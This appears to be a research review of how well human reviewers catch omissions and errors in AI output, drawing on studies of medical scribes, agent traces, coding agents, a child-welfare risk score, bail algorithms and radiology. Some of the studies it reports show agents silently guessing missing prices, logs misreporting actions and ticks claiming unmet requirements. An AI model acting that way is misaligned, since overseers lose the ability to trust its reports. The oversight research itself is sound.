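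In one case, neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor caught an unmarked omission. The doctor had dictated an order for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", and the signed note prescribed the drug every four hours.

### Is missing content harder to notice than wrong content?

O'Kane and colleagues write that omissions may be particularly difficult to identify because a reviewer has to notice what is missing, whereas a wrong statement is there to be corrected. This is plausible, and it fits the experiments with fault trees and hidden numbers. But the studies they cite were designed mainly to evaluate the notes that scribes produce, not the people who check them, so the claim is closer to a reasoned expectation than a measurement.

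Four studies allow a direct comparison.

| Study and reviewers | Omitted content caught | Other errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians | about 30% | about 35% |
| Zhou and colleagues (2026), four radiologists | 73% | 78% of additions, 79% of semantic errors |
| Wang and colleagues, three radiologists | 51% to 62% (includes contradictions) | 41% to 70% |
| Zhou and colleagues (2018), doctors signing their notes | 24% of missing words | 18% of added words, 39% of other errors |

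(The first row counts the two unrecognised emergencies as omissions. The last row gives net reductions, and most of those errors involved everyday words without clinical importance.)

The differences are small and inconsistent. In Kunming, the two less experienced radiologists caught a larger share of omissions and contradictions than of factual slips such as confusing left and right, while the most experienced one caught a smaller share. Fox and colleagues also interpret the study of patient messages as showing that reviewers catch both kinds of error at roughly equal rates, but they find that language models used as checkers are much weaker on omissions.

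The samples are too small to prove that reviewers catch omissions and wrong content at equal rates. In the study by Biro and colleagues, 20 physicians each judged two drafts with an omission and two with wrong content, which gives 40 judgements of each kind. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a catch rate about 25 percentage points higher for wrong content to one about 15 points higher for omissions. To distinguish reliably between catch rates of 25% and 35%, a study would need about 330 judgements of each kind, or more than 16 drafts of each kind for each of 20 physicians. In practice it would need even more, because judgements by the same physician tend to be similar.

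The study also used only two drafts of each kind, so a single unusual draft could change the result. A misspelled medicine and a missed blood clot differ in much more than whether the error is an omission, and adding more physicians would not separate the effects of these differences. The researchers would need many drafts, ideally in matched pairs in which one version leaves out a fact and the other states it wrongly.

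Only one of the 20 physicians corrected all four drafts. If each physician had an 80% chance of catching each error, independently of the other errors, about eight would have done so. The sample is too small to establish the physicians' exact catch rate, but a clinic still can't reasonably assume that its physicians will correct nearly all faulty drafts.

Every omission in the table left the reviewer a clue, whether a damaged sentence, a mismatch within a report, a patient's symptoms or the memory of their own dictation. The catch rates are probably far too high for omissions that leave no clue, such as the unopened amendment, so the table does not show that people generally notice missing facts as easily as wrong ones.

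## What happens when people check the work of AI agents?

Along with its finished text, an AI agent can leave a trace, which is a record of the steps it took. A trace could help the accounts manager by showing that no agent opened the attachment. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether people find agents' mistakes by reading traces, and their studies are small.

### The price of an aquarium pass

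*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 participants each. All participants worked at a large technology firm and had some experience with agents. The studies used Magentic-UI, a program in which an agent works through a task in a web browser. Users can edit the agent's plan, take over the browser, and read a running account of the agent's actions next to screenshots.

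In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The family had two adults and children aged five and two, and planned four visits a year. The agent had to find the prices, add up the cost of the tickets and compare the total with the cost of the passes.

Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common reason, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them found the correct answer. If the agent's estimate for the five-year-old's ticket is $5 too low, the savings come out $20 too low over four visits, and the final figure does not look odd.

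Three of these six participants noticed the gap, but none repaired it. With only six cases, the true share of people who would notice could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

The agent made other choices that affected the answer, and the researchers leniently accepted these defaults unless a participant asked for something else. For example, the aquarium's prices varied by day. Three participants noticed, but one wanted the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents qualify for their own prices. Only two participants noticed, one because the program raised the question and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Both asked for the resident price, but the agent failed to supply it.

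Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues later saw that this assumption depended on how a website displayed its prices. The agent consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington when it used the Seattle Children's Museum site, which lists all its prices on one page. It consistently assumed that the family lived outside Washington when it used the aquarium's site, which shows resident prices only after the visitor ticks a box. A user who had carefully checked the museum answer would have had no reason to expect the aquarium answer to rest on a different assumption about the same family.

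The running log of the agent's actions could also be wrong. In another task, a participant ordered food online and read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart, but the cart held two. The participant believed the log, although the browser window was on the same screen.

Agents have improved since these studies, so ten wrong answers out of twelve is a poor estimate of how often a current agent would fail at this task. The finding about people depends less on which model was used. But if better agents guess less often, users will have fewer chances to learn that agents sometimes guess.

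### Three ways to show what an agent did

Most participants found the trace wordy, repetitive or hard to follow, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three shorter displays in the second study. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether an agent's finished answers were correct.

One display was a flowchart of the agent's main actions. Another was a short summary with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The third was a list of requirements and assumptions. Requirements were conditions a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. Assumptions were choices the agent had made, such as assuming that a family buying museum passes did not want to bring guests.

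| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Summary with citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes |

(The counts follow from the published percentages. Participants could also answer that they had too little information, which counted as correct on some tasks.)

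The list may have worked better because it showed what was missing. One participant ranked it first because only it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other displays gave an impression of confidence. A line on the manager's screen reading "assumed that no amendment exists" would also show what information was missing.

However, the difference between 39% and 65% is weak evidence. Each display was used with different tasks, so the flowchart may have had the harder ones. Even if the tasks had been equally difficult, with 23 judgements per display the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 2 percentage points in favour of the flowchart to 54 in favour of the list.

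The researchers also wrote all the displays by hand, following the agent's account even where it was false. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the list showed a tick. A list made this way can reveal a guess that the agent recorded, but it would repeat "matches contract" just as the manager's screen does.

### Faster checking, more confidence and no more errors found

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list with the full trace. Users could click on a requirement or assumption to go to the relevant step and screenshot. A green tick meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark that its status was unknown, and a red cross that the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with an ordinary trace. The agent ran on GPT-5, a newer model than the GPT-4o used in the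 second study.

Half of the agent's answers were wrong, and two of the wrong ones left something out. The agent named one person instead of three when asked which members of Apple's board had not held top executive posts at the time they joined. It also answered that no film met the conditions in another question, although one did.

Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary trace and 77% with the new display, a difference the researchers do not consider meaningful. Their published averages are enough to calculate where the extra four points came from.

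| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers wrongly rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 4 min 31 s | 3 min 50 s |
| Confidence when catching an error (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught 54% of the errors with either display, and accuracy rose only because there were two fewer false alarms. But with 24 judgements per display, a real improvement of 20 percentage points could easily have gone undetected. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

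More worryingly, when participants accepted a wrong answer, those using the new display were more than a full point surer than those using the ordinary trace. They were also surer than when they had caught an error. The confidence interval for this effect is wide and only just excludes zero. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks raised participants' confidence, because they stand out on the screen even when the agent has wrongly marked a requirement as met.

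A firm might welcome the shorter checking time, but it should not take the extra confidence as a sign that its reviewers find more.

### Why a reasonable process persuades people

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked sensible. One wrote that the overall process seemed "quite reasonable" and that they could have followed a similar one. Participants were least accurate at judging wrong answers with the flowchart, which showed the process most prominently.

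Comparing the agent's steps with the steps they would take themselves is a good way for reviewers to find a missing step. One participant caught an error this way: the task asked for hikes recommended by people with children, and the agent had never checked whether the hikes' reviewers had any. But the comparison does not show whether the agent carried out each step properly. For the aquarium task, a sensible plan is to find the prices, multiply by the number of visits and subtract. A flowchart of this plan can look the same whether the agent found every price or guessed one of them.

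How much a sensible process should reassure a reviewer depends on how often wrong answers come with one. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time, and its process looks sensible in 95% of the cases where it is right and 80% of those where it is wrong. Bayes' rule gives

P(right | sensible process) = 0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.73

Looking at the process then raises the probability that the answer is right from 70% to 73%. If only 20% of the wrong answers came with a sensible process, it would rise to 92%. People who rely heavily on the process seem to assume something like the second case. That may be a fair assumption about a colleague, since someone who doesn't understand a task often plans it badly. But a language model can write a good plan for a common task and still fail at one step.

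People also check what is easy to check. In the third study, participants often confirmed the arithmetic or compared a screenshot with the text, but overlooked an error elsewhere. The accounts manager can check that 1,000 valves at €50 each come to the total on the invoice, but this doesn't show whether €50 is still the price.

Removing the agent's process from the screen would not solve the problem. Participants who had only the list of requirements and assumptions found it disconnected from what the agent had done and went back to the full trace twice as often as those with the flowchart. One participant described a limit that applied to every display. The participant had to trust that the agent's search was complete, because "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong".

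### Defects that pass the checks

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recorded whether participants found errors, but said less about what the participants' checks could have revealed. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 36 people who could program in Python, each of whom used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent delivered correct code on two tasks. On two others, its code had an obvious fault, which made an automatic check fail and display a comment about the problem. On the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning it broke one of the written requirements but still passed the automatic checks.

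The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could open the full requirements with one click, run the code on their own examples, question the agent or edit the code. They found and corrected 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), but the rate varied greatly between tasks.

| Silent defect | Found and corrected |
|---|---|
| Merges two classes when one starts exactly as the other ends | 1 of 12 |
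| Drops a member from the list of a second class | 3 of 12 |
| Keeps a machine's first status report instead of its latest | 4 of 12 |
| Keeps the first waiting-list request it reads instead of the earliest one made | 5 of 11 |
| Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different labels | 6 of 12 |
| Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 |

The defect with the machines is the most similar to the invoice case, because in both a later record should have replaced an earlier one. Two thirds of participants missed it. The 39% average catch rate applies only to these six defects, and could have been much higher or lower with six others.

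#### Checks that could not find the defect

Dissanayake and colleagues used recordings of each participant's messages, tests and edits to work out what they had checked. Participants were rarely inattentive in the ordinary sense. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did at least one check beyond the required one.

Many of those checks had little chance of exposing the defect. In 23 cases participants ran a generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In another five they tested for a plausible problem that the code did not have. These 28 cases and the six in which participants relied on the compulsory check alone make up 34 of the 43 misses. In five more, participants produced a result that exposed the defect but did not understand it, and in the last four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

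The refund task shows the difference between a generic check and a useful one. If a member pays €50 and gets €50 back, the total should be zero, but the faulty program gives €50. Anyone who tries this example will probably see the defect. Someone who instead tests a cancelled charge, which the program handles correctly, will have one more reason to trust the program.

The manager's check of the multiplication is generic in the same way. To find the amendment, she would have to look for something that could make the price wrong even though it matches the contract. Requiring every reviewer to do two checks would not help if both were of the arithmetic.

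#### What attention looks like from outside

Participants wore glasses that tracked their eyes and a watch that measured their pulse and breathing. None of these signals reliably predicted who would find a defect. Participants who corrected a defect moved their eyes less than those who didn't. But when the researchers compared each person's successes with their own failures, that difference disappeared for two measures of eye movement and reversed for a third.

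Participants' confidence was no better a guide, since they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the misses. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a full point higher, on a five-point scale, for the one they caught. Each rating needs to be compared with the same person's other ratings, because people use the scale differently.

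Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they corrected the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes correcting the defect, so the difference does not prove that slower checking finds more defects. Participants also spent a larger share of the time not typing on the tasks where they corrected the defect (62% against 43%), possibly because they were reading or thinking. A firm that measured diligence by clicks and keystrokes could therefore reward reviewers who miss defects.

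#### Experience and warnings

Knowledge of Python seemed to help. Beginners corrected 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used agents did no better than people who rarely did.

Participants also improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after the researchers showed them how their first solutions had performed. They did not check more often afterwards, but more of their checks addressed the actual requirements. Some of the gain may have come from practice or from suspecting a trap, which one participant admitted to. Still, the improvement fits the earlier finding that feedback helps when it shows people what they had not been told.

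An obvious fault may make people more careful only briefly. Participants corrected 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after an obvious fault, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the pattern suggestive. If the pattern holds, one good invoice after a bad one could restore the manager's trust.

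The tasks were short, the stakes were low and the researchers had planted the defects, so professional developers working on their own projects might do better. But the participants had an advantage over the manager, because their instructions stated the rule that the code had broken, while nothing in front of her mentions amendments.

### What oversight consists of at work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work.

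The developers did much of their oversight before the agent began. They wrote standing instructions, listed things it must never delete, drafted plans with it, and divided large jobs into small ones that they could test separately. Few watched the agent while it worked, probably because most of these small jobs took about a minute or less. Afterwards they reviewed the result, and they talked about this review more than any other part of oversight.

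How closely developers reviewed an agent's code depended on the job. One developer read and approved every line for serious projects, because colleagues relied on him to know exactly what the code did. Others let the agent work freely on prototypes. Some found the agent's code harder and slower to understand than their own. Each correction also made more work for them, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code too.

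To keep up, the developers used four shortcuts, each of which can hide a gap.

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it then did. This is the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite on the "faithful proxy". It works only if the agent follows the plan and succeeds at every step, which the aquarium agent did not.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. The participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues saw passing checks for every silent defect.
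- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasons or its summary of changes for anything odd. A missing fact seldom looks odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know. One developer had delivered a feature in a programming language that was new to him a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit".

One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. That confidence is reasonable only if the agents search in different places.

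Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that such shortcuts are necessary adaptations, not laziness, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. They are right that checking everything would cancel most of the benefit of using agents. But a shortcut is safe only if it catches faulty work, and the interviews can't show how often these shortcuts do, because they record what developers said about their habits and not how many faults they missed. Approval rates from deployed products are separate evidence. The developers also worked at well-funded firms and mostly gave agents small jobs. Longer jobs would leave more to review and make the shortcuts more tempting.

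### Reviewers who notice what is missing

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, offer some evidence that people notice gaps in work of this kind more often than the findings so far might suggest. They studied agent instruction files, which tell a coding agent how to work on a particular project, such as which commands to run and which folders to leave alone. No automatic test can show that such a file is complete, so someone has to read it.

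Yang and colleagues collected 2,870 proposed changes to these files from 2,246 popular software projects and sorted the reviewers' comments by subject. Human reviewers most often commented that a file was incomplete because it lacked a rule, command or example that the agent would need. Such comments made up 24.6% of the human reviewers' comments, compared with 5.4% of the AI reviewers' comments. The AI reviewers focused more on formatting, which made up 19.0% of their comments and 2.8% of the human ones.

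These reviewers noticed missing content without an alert. Many probably knew their project well enough to compare the file with what an agent needs to know. The accounts manager could do the same if she remembered the March negotiation.

To find out whether AI could replace such reviewers, the researchers gave three coding agents 446 of the proposals, along with all the project's files. They counted how many of 1,912 valid concerns raised by people also appeared in the agents' reviews. Codex recovered 1.3%, Claude Code 3.2% and OpenCode 3.9%. Of the 648 concerns about completeness, they recovered 5, 22 and 27, respectively. Together, the three agents recovered 6.9% of all 1,912 concerns.

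However, the comparison favours people by design. The list contained only concerns that a human reviewer had raised, so the human score was automatically 100%. An agent got no credit for finding a serious gap that nobody had noticed. Yang and colleagues also did not test how many of the concerns a second person would have raised, and two people reviewing the same file seldom write the same comments. The figures therefore show that these agents did not reproduce what people had noticed, but they cannot be used to estimate what share of all gaps either group finds.

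Effort also mattered, as almost a third of Codex's reviews were shorter than 600 characters and barely discussed the file. The researchers ran each agent only once, and a different model or a more specific instruction might produce better reviews. They also note that AI tools do far better on ordinary code, where single tools recovered 20% to 32% of the concerns in one benchmark.

Human and AI reviewers can be compared more directly on 139 proposals that both reviewed, in which an AI had written the instruction file. In 109 of them, the person raised a substantive concern that the AI reviewer had missed.

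Human reviewers can help only if they read the instruction file, though, and in 71.9% of the 2,870 proposals, neither a person nor an AI tool made a substantive comment on it. One reason may be that 69% of the proposals also changed other files, usually program code, which took up some of the reviewers' attention. In 949 cases, reviewers commented on other parts of the proposal but not on the instruction file, so a firm that counted every proposal with at least one comment as reviewed would include these too.

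## When does a reviewer's own knowledge fill the gap?

The people who spotted incomplete instruction files for coding agents probably noticed the gaps because they knew their own projects. The accounts manager has the same kind of advantage if she remembers discussing prices in March. The best field evidence that such knowledge can make up for missing information comes from a telephone hotline in Pennsylvania, where a computer fault removed facts from a risk score but not from the records that staff could open.

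### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, call screeners decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that condenses hundreds of items in public records into a score from 1 to 20. The tool predicts whether each child will be removed from the home and whether there will be another call to the hotline, and the screener sees the highest score in the family. If a child scores 18 or more for removal, the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

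*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines what the screeners did when the tool received wrong inputs. Some database queries returned zero instead of the family's history, so the model could score a family with several earlier referrals as if it had none. The researchers later recalculated what each score should have been. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far too low or too high.

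The fault did not affect what the screeners heard on the telephone, and they could still look up the correct history in the county's records system. In the terms of the invoice case, they had a summary with facts missing and unrestricted access to the source record.

When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of cases whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. The two rates would have been the same if screeners had followed only the displayed score. Outcomes mostly supported their decisions, as more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. Among families whose correct score called for the supervisor rule, the investigation rate was about the same even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

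The screeners did less well when the score was too high. They investigated 66% of all cases the tool flagged for the supervisor rule, and still investigated 57% of those it flagged by mistake. Below the highest scores, they treated overestimated cases much like correctly scored ones.

The fault did not occur at random, which weakens this evidence. In a later reanalysis under the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found that they could partly predict from the data which scores would be wrong. They therefore compared cases with the same correct score, allowing for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was right. If screeners had only corrected the error, the odds would have been the same in both groups. The difference suggests that the families whose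 displayed scores were too low were in more danger than even the correct score implied. These families were also more likely to receive services after an investigation, which supports that reading. Nobody can tell how much the screeners learned from the records and how much from the call.

The reanalysis also contains a hint of automation bias. In 41 cases the tool wrongly required a supervisor's approval, and screeners seem to have investigated these cases more often than the risk justified. The sample is too small to confirm this.

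This study does not show that people noticed a fault in the software. They may have formed their own view of each family and given the score limited weight. If so, they did not need to suspect that something was missing, which is the step where most participants in other experiments failed. In the same way, a manager who read the supplier's recent emails before every approval would find the amendment without doubting "matches contract".

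De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest some reasons for the result. The screeners had time to look at the raw data, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. Someone hired later might never develop the habit of working from the records. The tool also displayed no reasons or inputs. If it had, the screeners might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted what it showed and stopped opening the records.

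The outcome was less reassuring after a similar accident in Maryland, which involved errors in sentencing recommendations. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study which found that judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

### Bail judges who override an algorithm

People who override a machine's recommendation may have information it lacks, or only a hunch. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured which was more common among 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges decide whether defendants go free until trial. By law they may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm scores these risks and recommends release or detention. In 37,855 cases, the judges overrode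 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

A strict judge will see little misconduct because she releases few people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. But nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. To estimate this, the researchers used the court's practice of assigning judges more or less at random to defendants who arrived at the same time. They plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released, then extended the line to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone were released. They repeated this for groups below different risk scores to estimate the misconduct rate that the algorithm alone would have produced.

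They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 69% of the judges did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people, but that share is very rough, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

The judges may have had other aims, such as preventing violence even if that meant a few missed court dates, so the researchers repeated the analysis with misconduct weighted by its cost to society. In that analysis, 91% of the judges still did worse.

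#### Knowledge and noise

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and used the facts available to it similarly. To isolate what else the judges used, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. The better judges outperformed their imitation, while the worse judges did worse than theirs. The researchers infer that private information helped the better judges and added noise to the worse judges' decisions.

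They rightly call this evidence suggestive. It works by elimination, and their "better" group included every judge with more than about a 10% estimated chance of beating the algorithm. But other findings support the same conclusion. The worse judges were less likely to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact strongly predicts misconduct. They also gave too little weight to warnings that do predict it, such as a court officer's note that a defendant threatened others. After a different defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the worse judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' showed no detectable change. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and money, and the worse judges to demographic factors such as race.

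Years of experience did not predict which group a judge belonged to. The judges also had less information than the hotline staff. They usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted under five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything.

The difference between knowledge and noise would also matter in the accounts department. When agents report half the amendments, 5.3% of the invoices with no reported amendment have one. Suppose the manager holds 100 of these because the supplier's address looks odd, which has nothing to do with amendments. She saves €21,000 by stopping about five overpayments, but delaying about 95 sound payments costs €28,400, so the firm loses about €7,400. If she instead holds 100 because she remembers price talks, about 40 have an amendment, and the firm gains €142,000. At these costs, a clue justifies a hold if it is at least about 1.35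 times as common among amended invoices as among sound ones.

### Radiologists with a patient's history

Bail judges choose which facts to use, so a study of their decisions cannot show how much one extra source of information helps. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) controlled which information reviewers received. They had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays using the image alone or the image plus an AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history contained the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the scan, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI system had none of these, because privacy rules and practical obstacles make them hard to collect for training. The researchers judged accuracy against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, since most of the conditions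 being assessed have no definitive test.

Clinical history improved the radiologists' assessments. On average, the AI predictions did not improve the assessments, even though the predictions were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists did adjust their estimates towards the predictions. The predictions helped when the AI was confident or the radiologist was unsure, and did harm when the AI was unsure or the radiologist was confident.

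A combination of two mistakes fits this pattern best. Radiologists gave the AI system's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two as independent although both came partly from the same image. In the researchers' model, the second mistake could make AI advice harmful, but the first could not do so by itself because the radiologist would still gain something from each prediction. The second mistake is the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues describe in their model, and here the researchers inferred it from the decisions of working professionals.

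Someone can trust a system too little and still follow it too far, as in this invented case. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The system's positive finding is based on the same shadow, so it should multiply the odds by only 1.5, raising the chance to 27%. If the radiologist wrongly treated the finding as independent and trusted it fully, they would multiply the odds by 6 and reach 60%. Being sceptical of machines, they make the same mistake but give the finding half weight (on a logarithmic scale, the square root of 6, or about 2.4) and reach 38%. This is still well above 27%, and high enough for them to order treatment the patient may not need.

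This suggests that access to the supplier's emails would help the firm's manager more than another agent's opinion of the same contract. The comparison is loose, because the radiologists were given the history and didn't have to look for it.

#### Dividing the cases instead

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence correctly, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI system alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI predictions. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a similar result for fact-checking. The best policy automated the cases in which the AI system was confident and sent the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI prediction. Showing people the predictions added almost nothing beyond dividing the cases this way. People reacted too little to confident predictions,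 mainly because they overestimated how precise their own judgement was.

Using a system's confidence to decide which cases a person reviews makes sense when the system is less confident in the cases it gets wrong. It works badly when information is missing, because an agent that never opened the attachment has nothing to lower its confidence that €50 is the price. If a firm sent its manager only the low-confidence invoices, it would pay this one without her review, though she might have stopped it.

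### Averaging when a correction is needed

Even someone who holds a decisive fact can fail to make full use of it. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, propose that people combine their own forecast with an algorithm's by taking a weighted average, and that they keep the weight the same whether or not they know something extra:

final forecast = w × own forecast + (1 − w) × algorithm's forecast

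Suppose an algorithm predicts that the manufacturer will need 1,000 valves next month. The manager knows that a customer has just cancelled an order that would have used 300 of them, but the algorithm has no record of this. The correct forecast is now 700. If she gives that figure and the algorithm's equal weight, she orders 850. The following month, the algorithm predicts 1,000 again. She has no extra information this time, only a feeling that 900 will be enough. The same rule leads her to order 950, although she has no good reason to depart from 1,000. She therefore follows the algorithm too closely in the first month and not closely enough in the second.

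In an online experiment, participants saw an algorithm's forecasts while predicting demand for 20 products. They showed this bias towards averaging, which raised their prediction errors by 20% to 61%.

Two changes reduced the damage in further experiments. In one experiment, errors fell by 25% when participants could see which inputs the algorithm used, even though they could not see how it combined them. In the other, errors fell by 34% when an intervention steered people away from averaging and towards adjusting the forecast only for what they privately knew. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, an earlier paper, proposes building this adjustment into the question by asking people how much the algorithm should change its forecast to allow for facts it does not use. The manager would answer "minus 300" in the first month and "zero" in the second. The paper proves, in simplified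 models, that this question yields more accurate forecasts than asking for a full forecast when people's judgements contain random error.

An approval is a yes or a no, so a manager cannot average it. The closest she can come may be to hold about the same share of invoices every week, whatever she knows about them. A firm would encourage this if it set its reviewers a target rejection rate.

### A test for knowledge outside the inputs

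A manager may be unable to explain why one invoice bothers her and another does not. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) describes a test of whether such judgements use information that the algorithm's inputs lack. The test pairs cases with identical or nearly identical inputs, then repeatedly swaps the expert's judgements within randomly chosen pairs and recalculates their accuracy. If the expert relied only on the inputs, the swaps should make no systematic difference. If the original judgements are more accurate than almost all the swapped versions, the expert must have used something else.

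For example, a firm might find 20 pairs of invoices that look identical in everything the agents recorded. In each pair, one invoice turned out to have an amendment, and the manager held one and paid the other. If she has no extra information, she would hold the amended one in about ten pairs by chance. If she does so in 15, the firm has good evidence that she knows something the agents didn't record, because chance would produce 15 or more only about 2% of the time.

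The researchers applied the test to emergency physicians treating patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding at a large academic hospital system. They compared the physicians' admission decisions with a common risk score. The decisions contained information that the score did not, even though the score was arguably more accurate overall. A hospital that compared only accuracy would have concluded that the physicians had nothing to add.

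The test checks whether there is any extra information, while the information value defined earlier measures how much that information could be worth. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for people to improve on an algorithm. The physicians might know something useful about some patients but lose more by misjudging others than they gain from that knowledge. The test also requires the outcome of both invoices in each pair, so a firm would have to audit payments that nobody questioned.

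### The average across 106 experiments

The studies so far were chosen because they bear on private knowledge, so they are a poor guide to how well people and AI systems perform together in general. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a broader meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together.

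On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. They usually beat people working without AI, which is an easier test. An employer who only compared staff before and after adopting a system could therefore report a success even if the system alone would have done better.

Combining people with an AI system produced gains when the people were better at the task and losses when the system was better. The combinations also did better at creating content, such as text or images, than at making decisions. Approving a payment is a decision, and agents probably match invoices to contracts more accurately than a hurried manager does. If the average result holds here, her review would be more likely to spoil good recommendations than to correct bad ones.

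But an average over all invoices can hide where the manager helps. She may be worse than the agents at 950 invoices and better at the 50 with an unreported amendment, provided she can tell which those are. Field studies of other work have found both worse and better results when managers overrode software. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which managers who often overrode an algorithm's hiring advice ended up with worse employees. Fogliato and colleagues cite a study of shops in which managers improved on automatic stock orders by allowing for handling costs that the software left out.

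Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis predate current language models. As AI systems improve, people will outperform them at fewer tasks, and a reviewer's contribution will depend more on knowing facts the system was never given. Reviewers still seem able to contribute in this way to language models' work, since people reviewing AI-written instruction files often raised concerns that AI reviewers had missed.

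### What successful overrides have in common

One condition is that the reviewer has facts the system lacks, as the screeners, the better judges and the radiologists with a clinical history did. This condition has the strongest support because the radiology experiment varied it directly. The facts must also be relevant to the decision, as the judges who relied on addresses show. The manager meets the condition if she took part in the price talks or reads the supplier's emails. A reviewer in another country who sees only the agents' summary does not, no matter how capable she is.

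Reviewers also need to know what information the system lacked so they can tell when to depart from it. The participants who saw the algorithm's inputs made better use of their own knowledge. But knowing what the system lacked is not enough by itself. Most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm, even though they had received training on the scoring system and a full list of its factors.

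It is also harder for a reviewer to learn what an agent left out. The hotline's tool never used the telephone call, so a screener had to learn that only once. An agent chooses which files to open, and may read the attachments for one invoice and skip them for the next. The manager would need to know what it missed in each case, and she can't tell that from "matches contract".

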